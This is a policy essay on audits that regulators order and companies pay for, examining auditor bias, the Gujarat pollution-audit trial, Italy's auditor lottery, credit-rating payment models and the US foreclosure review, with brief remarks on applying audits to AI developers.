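# Audits That Regulators Order and Companies Pay For: How Independent They Are, and What This Means for AI

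## What is an audit that a regulator orders and the company pays for?

An ordered audit is an examination that a law, a regulator or a court requires of a company, called the auditee, which pays for the audit or carries it out itself. The audit compares something the auditee does or reports with a standard, such as a pollution limit, and ends in a written report. Regulators order audits of chemical plants, banks, food importers and firms that handle personal data. Laws passed or proposed in 2026, including one in Illinois, extend the practice to developers of the most capable AI models.

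In the usual arrangement, the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm", as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) put it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. An auditor who needs the firm's next contract has a reason to be lenient.

### Three forms, and some neighbours

Ordered audits take three forms. A company may examine itself and send the regulator the result, a practice sometimes called "first-party certification". It may hire an outsider to do the work. Or the regulator may hire the outsider and bill the company. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) did this in 5 of the 31 expert reviews it ordered in 2025/26, and left the firm to appoint the expert in the other 26.

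A voluntary audit is different because the company can opt out. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, studied eight US federal programs in which private firms check compliance, four of which concern voluntary standards such as the organic food label. A food company that dislikes the check can give up the label. A government inspection also differs, because public officials do the checking themselves.

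The yearly financial audit is the closest parallel to these audits. US law has required listed companies since the 1930s to pay outside auditors to check their accounts, so it technically meets the definition of an ordered audit. But financial auditors write mainly for investors and apply detailed accounting rules, whereas an audit of pollution or data handling serves a regulator and may use a standard as loose as "reasonable". Most of the theory of auditor bias comes from financial audits, and some of it may not apply to these other kinds.

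### Why regulators use it

In *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, gave the main reasons for using third parties. Agencies must oversee a growing number of companies and products, but their staff and budgets have not grown to match. Private firms have expertise that agencies lack, can check more often, and can work in countries where the agency has no inspectors.

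The cost also moves to the company, and it can be large. The 19 expert reviews completed for the FCA in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. That is a minor expense for a big bank, and ACUS was more worried about small businesses.

In exchange, the regulator gives up examining the company itself and reads someone else's account, which may be based on records that the company selected. It also needs staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one, which reduces the saving. ACUS insisted that the agency remains responsible for the outcome, and advised that the rules should require more rigor and independence where a violation could do serious harm. It suggested rules on who may act as an auditor, how companies select one, what work the auditor must do and what the auditor must report, along with agency oversight. The list does not address payment, except for how much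 the audit costs the company.

### Six control points

Audits can differ in six respects: selection of the auditor, payment, scope, evidence, the report, and checks on the auditor. A hypothetical case shows how.

Larkfield runs a payments app. Under a consent order, a binding settlement with a regulator, it must delete customers' data within 30 days of a request in at least 90% of cases. Every two years it must hire an outside auditor to report on whether it meets this requirement.

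Three firms bid. Two plan to open test accounts and ask Larkfield to delete them. The third plans to rely on Larkfield's records and staff interviews, and is cheaper. Larkfield picks the third, which has good credentials (selection). The fee covers 200 hours, so the auditor plans a small sample. The partner in charge also knows that the job comes up again in two years and that Larkfield will soon want tax advice (payment).

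The order covers "customer requests". Larkfield's contract with the auditor defines these as requests made through the app's web form, which receives 12,000 of the 15,000 yearly requests (scope). Larkfield exports the web-form log, and the auditor draws 40 requests from it and finds that 38 met the deadline. That is 95%, the same as the true rate for the web form. The other 3,000 requests come by phone and letter. Clerks enter those by hand, and only 40% meet the deadline, but they are not in the log (evidence). Across all 15,000 requests the rate is 84%, and Larkfield is in breach.

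Two managers mention the backlog in interviews, and the auditor includes it in the draft report. Larkfield's lawyers point out, correctly, that phone requests fall outside the contract. The auditor moves the remark to a separate letter to management, which the regulator never receives (report). An official at the regulator checks that the report covers the required headings and files it, and nobody phones in a test request (checks on the auditor).

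No one has lied. Each choice can reasonably be defended, and the 95% is accurate for the requests it covers. Yet the regulator believes that Larkfield obeys the order. A rule against false statements would not have caught this, so it matters who controls each of the six points.

### What the auditor's signature promises

Suppose Larkfield had opened the process by writing, "We delete data on time in at least 90% of cases." That sentence is a management assertion, which is a company's own statement about its performance or controls. An auditor may test the assertion or accept it without testing it.

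*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts, allows two designs. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the matter being audited, and the auditor gives a conclusion on the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. To find the phone requests, Larkfield's auditor would have needed to carry out a direct engagement or be much more suspicious in an attestation engagement.

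Attestation can become circular. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, examined the audits that the US Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy regulator, required of Google and Facebook. She summarized the problem as a company asserting that its privacy program is reasonable and an auditor certifying the program based on that assertion. A security expert she quotes compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete builds the bar, writes down its height and clears it, while the certifier confirms only that the jump took place. Under IAASB's definition, the auditor needs sufficient evidence in either design, so attestation need not work this way. It becomes circular when the auditor takes the assertion as proof, or when the company has also written the standard that the assertion has to meet.

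Auditors also give their conclusions with one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of wrongly passing a seriously misstated claim to an "acceptably low level" and gives a positive opinion, roughly "in our view the statement is correct". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a serious misstatement. The definitions don't put a number on either risk. Readers misunderstand a limited assurance report if they take "nothing came to our attention" to mean "we looked hard and it is fine". If the auditee may choose the level, it can opt for the weaker check.

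Independence also has two senses. An auditor is independent in fact if the auditor's judgment is unbiased, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe it is. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2021) requires accountants who audit listed companies to be independent in both senses. It considers an accountant independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgment. The SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, or has the auditor checking the auditor's own work, acting as the client's manager, or advocating for the client.

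The appearance of independence is much easier to regulate than actual independence, because outsiders can see whether an auditor owns shares in a company or has a consulting contract with it, but not how the auditor reaches its judgments. Larkfield's auditor could own no Larkfield shares, have no relatives on Larkfield's staff, and still produce the same report.

### How payment can bias an auditor

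The plainest way that being paid by the company could bias an auditor is through the hope of repeat business. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, a review of research on financial auditing, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) note that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some audit firms bid low for the audit in the hope of selling the client other services later, and by 1999 such services brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue. A large firm can survive losing almost any client, but the career of the partner who runs the account depends on keeping that client happy. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that companies' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

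Companies can also seek out lenient auditors. Suppose ten honest auditors differ in strictness, so that some count a deletion two days late as a failure and others let it pass. If companies choose their auditors, the lenient ones get the work, and the average report becomes more favorable even though no auditor has changed their standards. Low prices can be a sign of this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found environmental audits selling for less than it cost to take the required measurements.

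The remaining route is unconscious bias. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argue that bias usually enters while the auditor is weighing the evidence, without the auditor noticing. The common picture is instead of an auditor who first reaches a fair judgment and then decides whether to report it honestly. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) used the same argument to explain why good accountants do bad audits.

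Their main evidence came from a bargaining experiment. Participants read the file of a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, took the part of plaintiff or defendant, and predicted what a neutral judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much higher sums than defendants did. Paying people for accuracy did not measurably reduce the gap. Neither did explaining the bias to them, because they then expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The gap shrank when roles were assigned after everyone had read the file, which suggests that the side people are on affects how they read the evidence. This may be a problem for audits, since an auditor knows who the client is before reading any documents.

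A later study, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), gave 139 working auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = .037). The participants' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .081).

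The effect is modest, and because the cases had no right answers, it does not establish which group judged better. An investor's auditor may lean towards caution just as a company's auditor leans towards approval. But the treatment was about as weak as it could be, since it was only a line of text, with no fee and no client to face next year. The participants also had reason to be wary of bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after the Enron accounting scandal, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

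The same experiment tested a 2006 argument by Moore and colleagues that people more readily approve someone else's slanted figure than produce one themselves. Half the auditors made their own valuation before judging the company's, and half did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference, so the experiment did not support this objection to attestation. Attestation may still be a weak form of audit because of what it leaves unexamined.

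### Reputation and liability

Defenders of the arrangement reply that auditors can sell audits only if people trust their word. A firm with many clients should refuse to risk its reputation for one of them, and economists argued in the early 1980s that large audit firms should therefore resist pressure better than small ones. Auditors also risk being sued. After the American drugstore chain Phar-Mor overstated its earnings by $985 million, a jury found its auditors liable to investors for fraud, and in another case that Bazerman and colleagues cite, a jury awarded investors $200 million. Professional pride may help too. In an experiment reported by Newswise, a research news service, stronger pressure from the client led auditors to propose smaller corrections to its accounts, but only up to a point. Auditors who felt that the pressure threatened their self-image as independent professionals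 proposed larger corrections.

The critics accept that these forces exist but doubt that they are strong enough. Losing a client does immediate and certain harm, while a lawsuit may come years later or never. Moore and colleagues add that studies of whether bigger audit firms are more independent have been inconclusive, and that a 1995 US law reduced accounting firms' liability. Threats also work best on people who know they are doing wrong, and an auditor whose bias is unconscious sees nothing to fear. The pushback experiment fits this view fairly well, since it implies that crude pressure can backfire while polite pressure works.

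The reputation argument looks even weaker for ordered audits outside finance. It depends on mistakes coming to light and on someone being able to punish them. Investors discover false accounts when the company collapses, and they can sue. A customer whose data Larkfield failed to delete will probably never find out. According to Gray, the public versions of the Google and Facebook audits were so heavily redacted that readers learned little from them. An audit firm can hardly gain or lose a reputation for accuracy through reports that outsiders can't check.

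Settling the dispute requires an independent measurement of whatever the auditor measured, and the same auditors working under different arrangements. Counting favourable reports isn't enough, because they may reflect compliant companies or lenient auditors, and a list of scandals leaves out the audits that went right. If reputation and liability are enough to keep auditors accurate, their figures should match the independent ones no matter who pays. If the hope of repeat business biases auditors, the same auditor should become more accurate once the company being audited no longer controls the job. If companies are picking lenient auditors, assigning auditors at random should make the average report more accurate even if no individual auditor changes. And if bias is as hard to shift as Bazerman and colleagues suggest, better incentives for accuracy should achieve little. Duflo and colleagues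 ran an experiment close to this design in Gujarat, where a separate agency measured the same pollutants at the same places in the plants after the audits.

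## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Who chose and paid the auditor mattered a great deal in Gujarat. In a trial covering the audit years 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to stop a group of industrial plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. They also had engineers check the auditors' readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

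### The old system

The board oversees roughly 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that inspections were not working and ordered each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm, which the plant hires and pays. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and report the readings to the plant and the board.

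The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off firms that file inaccurate reports. A plant that submits no audit risks being closed and losing its water and electricity. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board barely reviewed them, and industry went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped because the board wasn't following up.

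The prices fit this account. Control plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (around $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for this type of audit. A lottery put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the old system as controls. The treatment had four parts:

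- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work with a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits came unannounced.
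- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured pollution at 408 plants.

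### What the auditors reported

The clearest example is particulate matter, the dust in chimney gases. At control plants, auditors reported 93% of dust readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants reported about 85% of readings within the limit, while the engineers found about 56%. The study uses this difference of 29 percentage points as its measure of false compliance. The measure is a share of individual readings, so it does not mean that 29% of plants had a false audit. The researchers favored control plants whose auditors also worked in the treatment group, so the figure may not describe the whole market.

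Advance notice of the audits does not seem to explain the difference between the auditors' readings and the engineers'. Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the engineers did not, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the audit. If that were the explanation, the auditors should have recorded more very low dust readings than the engineers, but they recorded fewer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit even for clean plants, because that was cheaper than taking a sample.

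The rate of false compliance reports was 23 percentage points lower in the treatment group, a reduction of 81%. Some false reporting remained, as treatment auditors put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

### The same firms reported differently

Some or all of this improvement could have come from plants losing the power to pick lenient firms. To test this, the researchers compared the same firms' audits under the old and new terms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited some plants under the old terms and others under the new at the same time.

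Auditors from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant. Without limiting the comparison to audits by the same firm, the difference was 15 points. A shift towards stricter firms therefore explains little or none of the effect, and the terms of the job changed what a firm reported. Extra money or knowing that researchers were watching is also unlikely to have made firms more honest on its own, since either should have affected all their audits.

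The within-firm evidence is weaker for accuracy. The new terms removed nearly 70% of the underreporting, as measured against the back-checks. Within firms, the estimate drops to about half and is not statistically significant (p = .12). A firm can also employ several teams, so some firms may have sent different people to the two groups of plants.

Duflo and colleagues present the trial as a test of the claim by Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are involved with a client. Better incentives clearly helped. But auditors who invent readings know they are doing so, so the trial is much better evidence about deliberate misreporting than about honest auditors who lean towards the client when the facts are unclear.

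### Cleaner plants

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, with readings in the final survey averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of the control plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. A difference of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

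Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement also seems to have come from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The average effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They believe the high readings are real because the same plants had broken the limits before.

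The way the board enforced its limits probably explains why only the worst plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit therefore had serious consequences for a very dirty plant but made little difference to one slightly over the limit. Honest auditing is unlikely to reduce pollution if the regulator ignores bad reports.

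### What the trial leaves open

The researchers tested the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the effect came from choosing the auditor, paying the auditor or checking the work.

The parts probably need each other. If plants still choose the auditor, a flat fee does not stop them from shopping for a lenient one. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor cannot afford to take the samples. And if nobody checks the work, a firm can accept a higher fee and keep inventing figures. The researchers estimated that doing the work added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of each audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so the typical firm would have made more money by taking the new fee and still not measuring anything.

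Two patterns suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy had effects of their own. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at control plants, apparently because they realized that the engineers might check their work there too. The researchers did not randomize when the accuracy pay started, and they call the evidence on back-checks tentative.

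Another difference between the trial and a permanent system is that the researchers funded the central pool, whereas a regulator would have to charge the plants or use taxes. A levy should work much the same way as long as a plant's payment doesn't depend on what its auditor finds, but the trial did not test one. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but stress that the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions.

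Better auditors also don't solve the problem of plants that file no report. About 30% of plants in both groups filed none in the first year, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been more likely not to file. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors.

The back-check may be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure the dust from the same chimney again, so a large gap between the two readings is good evidence that something is wrong. If an audit asks whether a bank's controls or an AI developer's safety measures are adequate, two honest experts may disagree, and their disagreement does not show which one was lenient. A back-check also covers only what the auditor examined. At Larkfield, the hypothetical payments company, a second look at the same 40 web requests would have confirmed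 the auditor's 95% figure and missed the phone requests.

### From one state to the whole of India

The Gujarat board adopted much of the design, though slowly. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations that had supported the trial, the board acted on recommendations to assign auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee. It approved changes in 2012 and issued the new scheme in January 2015. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, adds in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. Because both organizations were involved in the trial, they have an interest in showing that it had influence. Their accounts establish that the rules changed, but not that audits under the permanent scheme are as accurate as those in the trial.

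Ten years later, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published national rules, the Environment Audit Rules, on August 29, 2025. They create a register of certified environment auditors, who are to take samples, report violations and calculate compensation for environmental damage. The audits supplement government inspections, and if an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's report prevails.

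Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random. Rule 12 also restricts conflicts of interest. For example, auditors may not audit a project if they have a financial interest in it or prepared its environmental impact assessment. An auditor who falsifies or conceals facts can lose the right to practice.

Rule 14 leaves the auditor's fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. Plants could end up paying into a common fund, or paying their assigned auditor directly at a negotiated price. The Gujarat trial suggests that this choice matters, because a randomly assigned auditor still needs enough money to do the measurements. The rules also make a central agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance, but its list of duties does not set a rate for back-checks.

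The lottery may also have a gap. Rule 3 lists, among an auditor's tasks, audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. This could mean that companies may commission extra audits for their own purposes, while the lottery governs the compulsory ones. But if those extra audits can also satisfy the regulator, companies can still choose their own auditors, as they did under the old arrangement. Auditors have the power to enter premises and collect samples only for work assigned by government bodies, so an auditor chosen by the company would have to rely on its cooperation. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues more broadly that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

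Putting the rules into practice has taken a long time. The government designated the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, as the central agency on March 18, 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. Its job is to certify, register and monitor the auditors. On May 26 the council announced that application forms for auditors would be available "soon", and it listed the certification exam as coming soon too. It also issued a correction telling people to disregard draft guidelines that had gone online by mistake during a test of its website.

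The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, was more definite, telling ANI (2026), in *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, that the government had made it mandatory for companies with environmental permits to submit an audit. Yet on December 1, 2026, India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) still described its subject as "preparing businesses for compliance". It is unclear whether any auditor has yet received a project by lottery under the national rules. India shows that a government can write random assignment into national law, but it does not yet provide evidence of how well this works at that scale.

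### Italy's lottery for municipal auditors

Until 2011, Italian mayors could choose and reappoint the auditors who checked their town's budget. A law passed that year, as part of a larger austerity package, replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw. The law had already passed when Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

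Each town moved to the lottery only when its current auditor's term ran out, while the rest of the package took effect immediately, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this delay to compare towns that had switched with towns that were still waiting. The date an auditor's term ends should have little to do with a town's finances, so the comparison comes fairly close to an experiment.

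After the switch, towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, and the improvement lasted. Most of the improvement came from a sizeable increase in the taxes they raised. The lottery also broke existing connections between auditors and mayors. Its effects were larger in towns where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture, which means serving the mayor's interests instead of checking the mayor.

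The lottery is in one way cleaner evidence on who should choose the auditor than the Gujarat trial, because the towns that switched to it did not also gain back-checks and accuracy bonuses. This suggests that taking away the auditee's choice can have an effect by itself. But the lottery also ended the auditor's hope of reappointment by the mayor, so it is hard to separate the effect of which auditor gets the job from the effect of what that auditor could gain by pleasing the mayor.

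The study's main outcome is also only an indirect measure of audit quality. Nobody rechecked the towns' accounts, the way engineers remeasured the chimneys in Gujarat. The national government wanted larger surpluses, and an auditor could push a town towards them without producing a more accurate report. The financial results suggest that independent auditors were stricter and that mayors responded, but they do not prove it on their own.

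A lottery could be less useful for companies than for towns. Italian towns do broadly the same job under the same national rules, so an accountant who has audited one can understand the next. An auditor sent at random to a chemical company or a bank may need months to learn how it works, and may depend on the company's staff for explanations in the meantime. Vannutelli found that the lottery's benefits grew with the auditor's expertise, and raised the possibility of a trade-off between bias and information. An auditor picked by the mayor may be too friendly, but may also know more about the town.

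A regulator could ease that trade-off by drawing auditors only from a list of specialists, or by keeping a randomly assigned auditor in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's books is expensive. Longer assignments give the auditor and company more time to grow comfortable with each other, although the company still cannot reward the auditor with a renewal.

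### Who pays for a credit rating

The effect of payment is harder to study separately, because whoever pays for an audit usually also picks the auditor. Credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, partly solve this problem. Some agencies charge the company that issues the debt and others charge the investors who use the ratings, so researchers can compare ratings of the same company from both kinds of agency.

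Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared one agency of each kind. The two agencies' ratings differed more for companies that plausibly had more business to offer the agency paid by issuers. This pattern suggests that payment influenced the ratings, because an agency that simply used a more generous scale should be about equally generous to every company.

A gap in ratings does not show which agency is right, since one paid by investors might be too harsh. A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, comes closer to measuring accuracy. It compared two teams' judgments within a single agency about collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks divide up and sell to investors. The surveillance team made more accurate judgments than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The difference between their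 judgments also predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. A person's distance from the client may therefore matter even when the same company pays everyone.

These studies add evidence from a rich country with large, well-known firms, where Gujarat's small audit shops and missing measurements might seem irrelevant. They are weaker than the Gujarat trial on cause and effect, because companies weren't randomly assigned to agencies, and those that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings. Ratings are also forecasts that can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repays or defaults, while many regulatory audits are never tested in a similar way.

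It is also hard to find an equivalent of the investor who pays. Investors buy ratings because a bad loan costs them money. People who live downstream of a dye factory have at least as much at stake, but they will not pool their money to commission an audit. For most ordered audits, the realistic alternative to payment by the company is payment through the regulator or a common fund.

A smaller reform is to keep the same payer but change when it pays. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee if it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

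## Are independence rules and the regulator's approval enough?

When a company keeps the right to choose and pay its auditor, regulators usually set rules about which firms count as independent and approve the company's choice before the work starts. The US Independent Foreclosure Review, which began in 2011, had both safeguards. Regulators vetted the consultants and approved their work plans. By the end of 2012 the consultants had earned about $2 billion and finished about 14% of the files, and early in 2013 the regulators called off most of the review.

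### How the review worked

Mortgage servicers collect payments on home loans and carry out foreclosures, in which a lender takes the home of a borrower who has fallen behind. In September 2010, allegations emerged that staff at several servicers were signing foreclosure documents without checking them. Federal regulators examined 14 large servicers, found serious weaknesses, and placed them under consent orders in April 2011. They later placed two more servicers under orders. The regulators in charge were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve.

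Each servicer had to hire an independent consultant to find borrowers who had lost money through errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010, and the servicer then had to compensate them. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible to ask for a review of their case, and the consultants also chose files themselves. The consultants had to judge, for example, whether the fees were reasonable and whether the servicer had foreclosed on someone who was still negotiating easier loan terms. Some files ran to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours.

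The servicers proposed the consultants, signed contracts that set the scope of their work, and paid them. The regulators could reject a consultant or a contract, but they did not control payment.

### What counted as independent

The OCC's test of independence was narrow, according to *Safety and Soundness* (2013), a report by the Treasury Department's inspector general. A consultant could not review foreclosure work that it had done itself, but it could review a servicer's foreclosures even if it had done other work for that servicer, including work on mortgages. The test covered only one of the relationships that the SEC looks for in financial audits, an auditor checking its own work, and did not address a consultant's hope of future contracts.

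The OCC replied that it could not exclude every firm that had worked for the bank under review, because too few firms had the staff and expertise for the job. This was a real constraint, since seven firms supplied all 14 of the original consultant teams. But with so few firms available, the same ones keep working for the same banks.

To apply the test, the OCC asked consultants to list their past foreclosure work for the servicer. It also relied on their written pledges of independence, on regular discussions with them, and on their fear of losing future work if they hid a conflict. That fear might discourage a firm from lying about its past work, but it does little to stop a firm from disclosing everything and then deciding doubtful cases in the servicer's favor.

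Allonhill, a consultant reviewing Aurora Bank's foreclosures, had not listed all its earlier work, and OCC removed it in May 2012 after learning of the conflict of interest. Treasury OIG concluded that the case showed the limits of the first check but that later monitoring had worked here. It is hard to say how well monitoring worked in general, because an unnoticed conflict would look the same as a clean record.

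According to news reports, another problem arose at Bank of America, where staff from its consultant, Promontory, were checking review work that the bank had done itself. That arrangement could pass the OCC's test, since Promontory was not reviewing its own work. But it would let the bank shape the evidence, much as a company does when an auditor starts from management's assertion. New York's financial regulator later took action against several bank consultants over other assignments.

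OCC could have made up for a weak entry test by checking the consultants' work, but Treasury OIG found that OCC had done little checking by August 2012. It relied on the consultants to identify the eligible loans and draw the samples correctly, and kept few records of its own oversight. The servicers wrote the summaries of their weekly meetings with regulators and consultants.

### The fees

According to Treasury OIG, servicers had paid consultants about $2 billion by November 2012, and no borrower had received compensation. By December, the consultants had finished roughly 100,000 files, or about $20,000 per file, although the money also paid for setting up the reviews and for files still in progress.

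High fees are not evidence that the consultants were lenient. Costs rose as the work went on, and errors in a sample could lead to more sampling, so a consultant that cared only about this job had a reason to find errors and take its time. The reason to go easy on a bank was the prospect of later work from it, and the size of these fees does not measure that prospect.

### What the regulators approved

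The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked at the work plans the regulators had approved. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) traced many of the differences between the plans to a gap in the regulators' guidance.

The regulators told consultants to sample files with "3 percent precision" and 95% reliability, but did not say what error rate to expect. That rate affects how many files a consultant needs. Eight of the 14 reviews assumed that there would be no errors, three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. Consultants also disagreed about what "precision" meant. Some took 3% as the highest error rate they could accept, and others as the margin of error around their estimate. GAO compared two of the resulting plans:

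| | Consultant A | Consultant B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate | 0% | 10% |
| Files sampled in each loan category | about 100 | about 370 |
| Files with errors that lead to more checks | 1 | 5 |
| Likely true error rate if 2 files have errors | below 6.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Next step if 2 files have errors | check more files | stop |

Both plans are defensible. If 3% of loans had errors, a sample of 100 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample is good evidence that the rate is lower. But the plans treat borrowers differently. If 1% of the loans in a category have errors, Consultant A has about a 63% chance of finding at least one and looking further, while Consultant B has only about a 31% chance of finding five. A borrower whose file was not in the first sample would be more likely to have it reviewed later under Consultant A's plan.

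The regulators had reviewed and approved all these plans. OCC staff told GAO they realized only afterwards that the consultants were using different expected error rates.

The regulators issued the rest of the guidance gradually, in 29 joint documents between May 2011 and October 2012. Consultants had to rewrite questions, retrain staff and redo files as the instructions changed. Each consultant wrote its own test questions, and one list had about 2,600 while another had 16,000. The consultants' law firms often interpreted state foreclosure law differently. The regulators read some of the questions but did not compare them across consultants. They planned to look for inconsistencies after all the reviews were complete, which an OCC official did not expect before 2014.

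Regulators also had no good way to tell when a consultant had done enough. Federal Reserve staff expected consultants to continue until they found no more errors in new samples. GAO pointed out that this would not show they had found most of the harmed borrowers. It suggested using a random sample of all a servicer's borrowers to estimate how many had been harmed, and comparing that estimate with the number the consultant had found. Most consultants had drawn such a sample but had not designed it for that purpose.

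### How the review ended

In January 2013 the regulators announced agreements to end the review at 13 servicers, and two more agreed that summer. Together the 15 servicers had to pay $3.9 billion in cash and provide $6 billion in help to avoid foreclosure. Only OneWest continued its review.

The regulators negotiated the cash payment without knowing how many borrowers had been harmed. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that consultants across all servicers had found financial harm in 6.5% of the files they had finished by December 2012. Among 11 servicers that settled in January 2013, the rate ranged from zero at some to 23.9% at another, and one consultant had not finished any files.

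OCC used the 6.5% rate to estimate that the full review would have led to $1.2 billion in compensation. It also estimated that finishing the reviews would cost servicers $2.9 billion, including the money they had set aside for borrowers. The settlement was larger than either figure. GAO calculated that even if every servicer had matched the highest reported harm rate, compensation would have come to $3.7 billion. Borrowers as a group may therefore have done better from the settlement than from the review. But this comparison assumes the consultants' harm rates were accurate. If the consultants missed many errors, the review should have paid out more.

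The payments also were not based on how much harm each servicer had done or each borrower had suffered. The regulators generally set each servicer's share by its number of eligible borrowers, so a careless servicer paid about as much per borrower as a careful one. Most servicers then sorted borrowers into payment categories using their database records, such as whether someone had applied for a loan modification. The largest group, about 1.2 million people, received between $300 and $500 each.

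GAO illustrated the result with a hypothetical borrower who was covered by a law protecting members of the military from foreclosure, but whose servicer had not broken that law. Depending on the servicer's records and whether it paid for a further file review, the same borrower could receive $125,000, $3,000 or $300.

### Captured consultants or poor design?

One explanation for the failure is that the consultants were captured by the banks that hired them. They had reason to hope for more work, and the independence test did not address this. Lenient consultants could be one reason that harm rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% among four servicers whose consultants had finished between 22% and 27% of their files.

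But so could differences between the servicers, or the order in which consultants reviewed files. Some began with the cases borrowers had asked them to review, and others with their own samples. The consultant that reported harm in 23.9% of files does not look captured. The unfinished reviews also confirmed several weaknesses that regulators had found in 2010, including foreclosures on people who had filed for bankruptcy.

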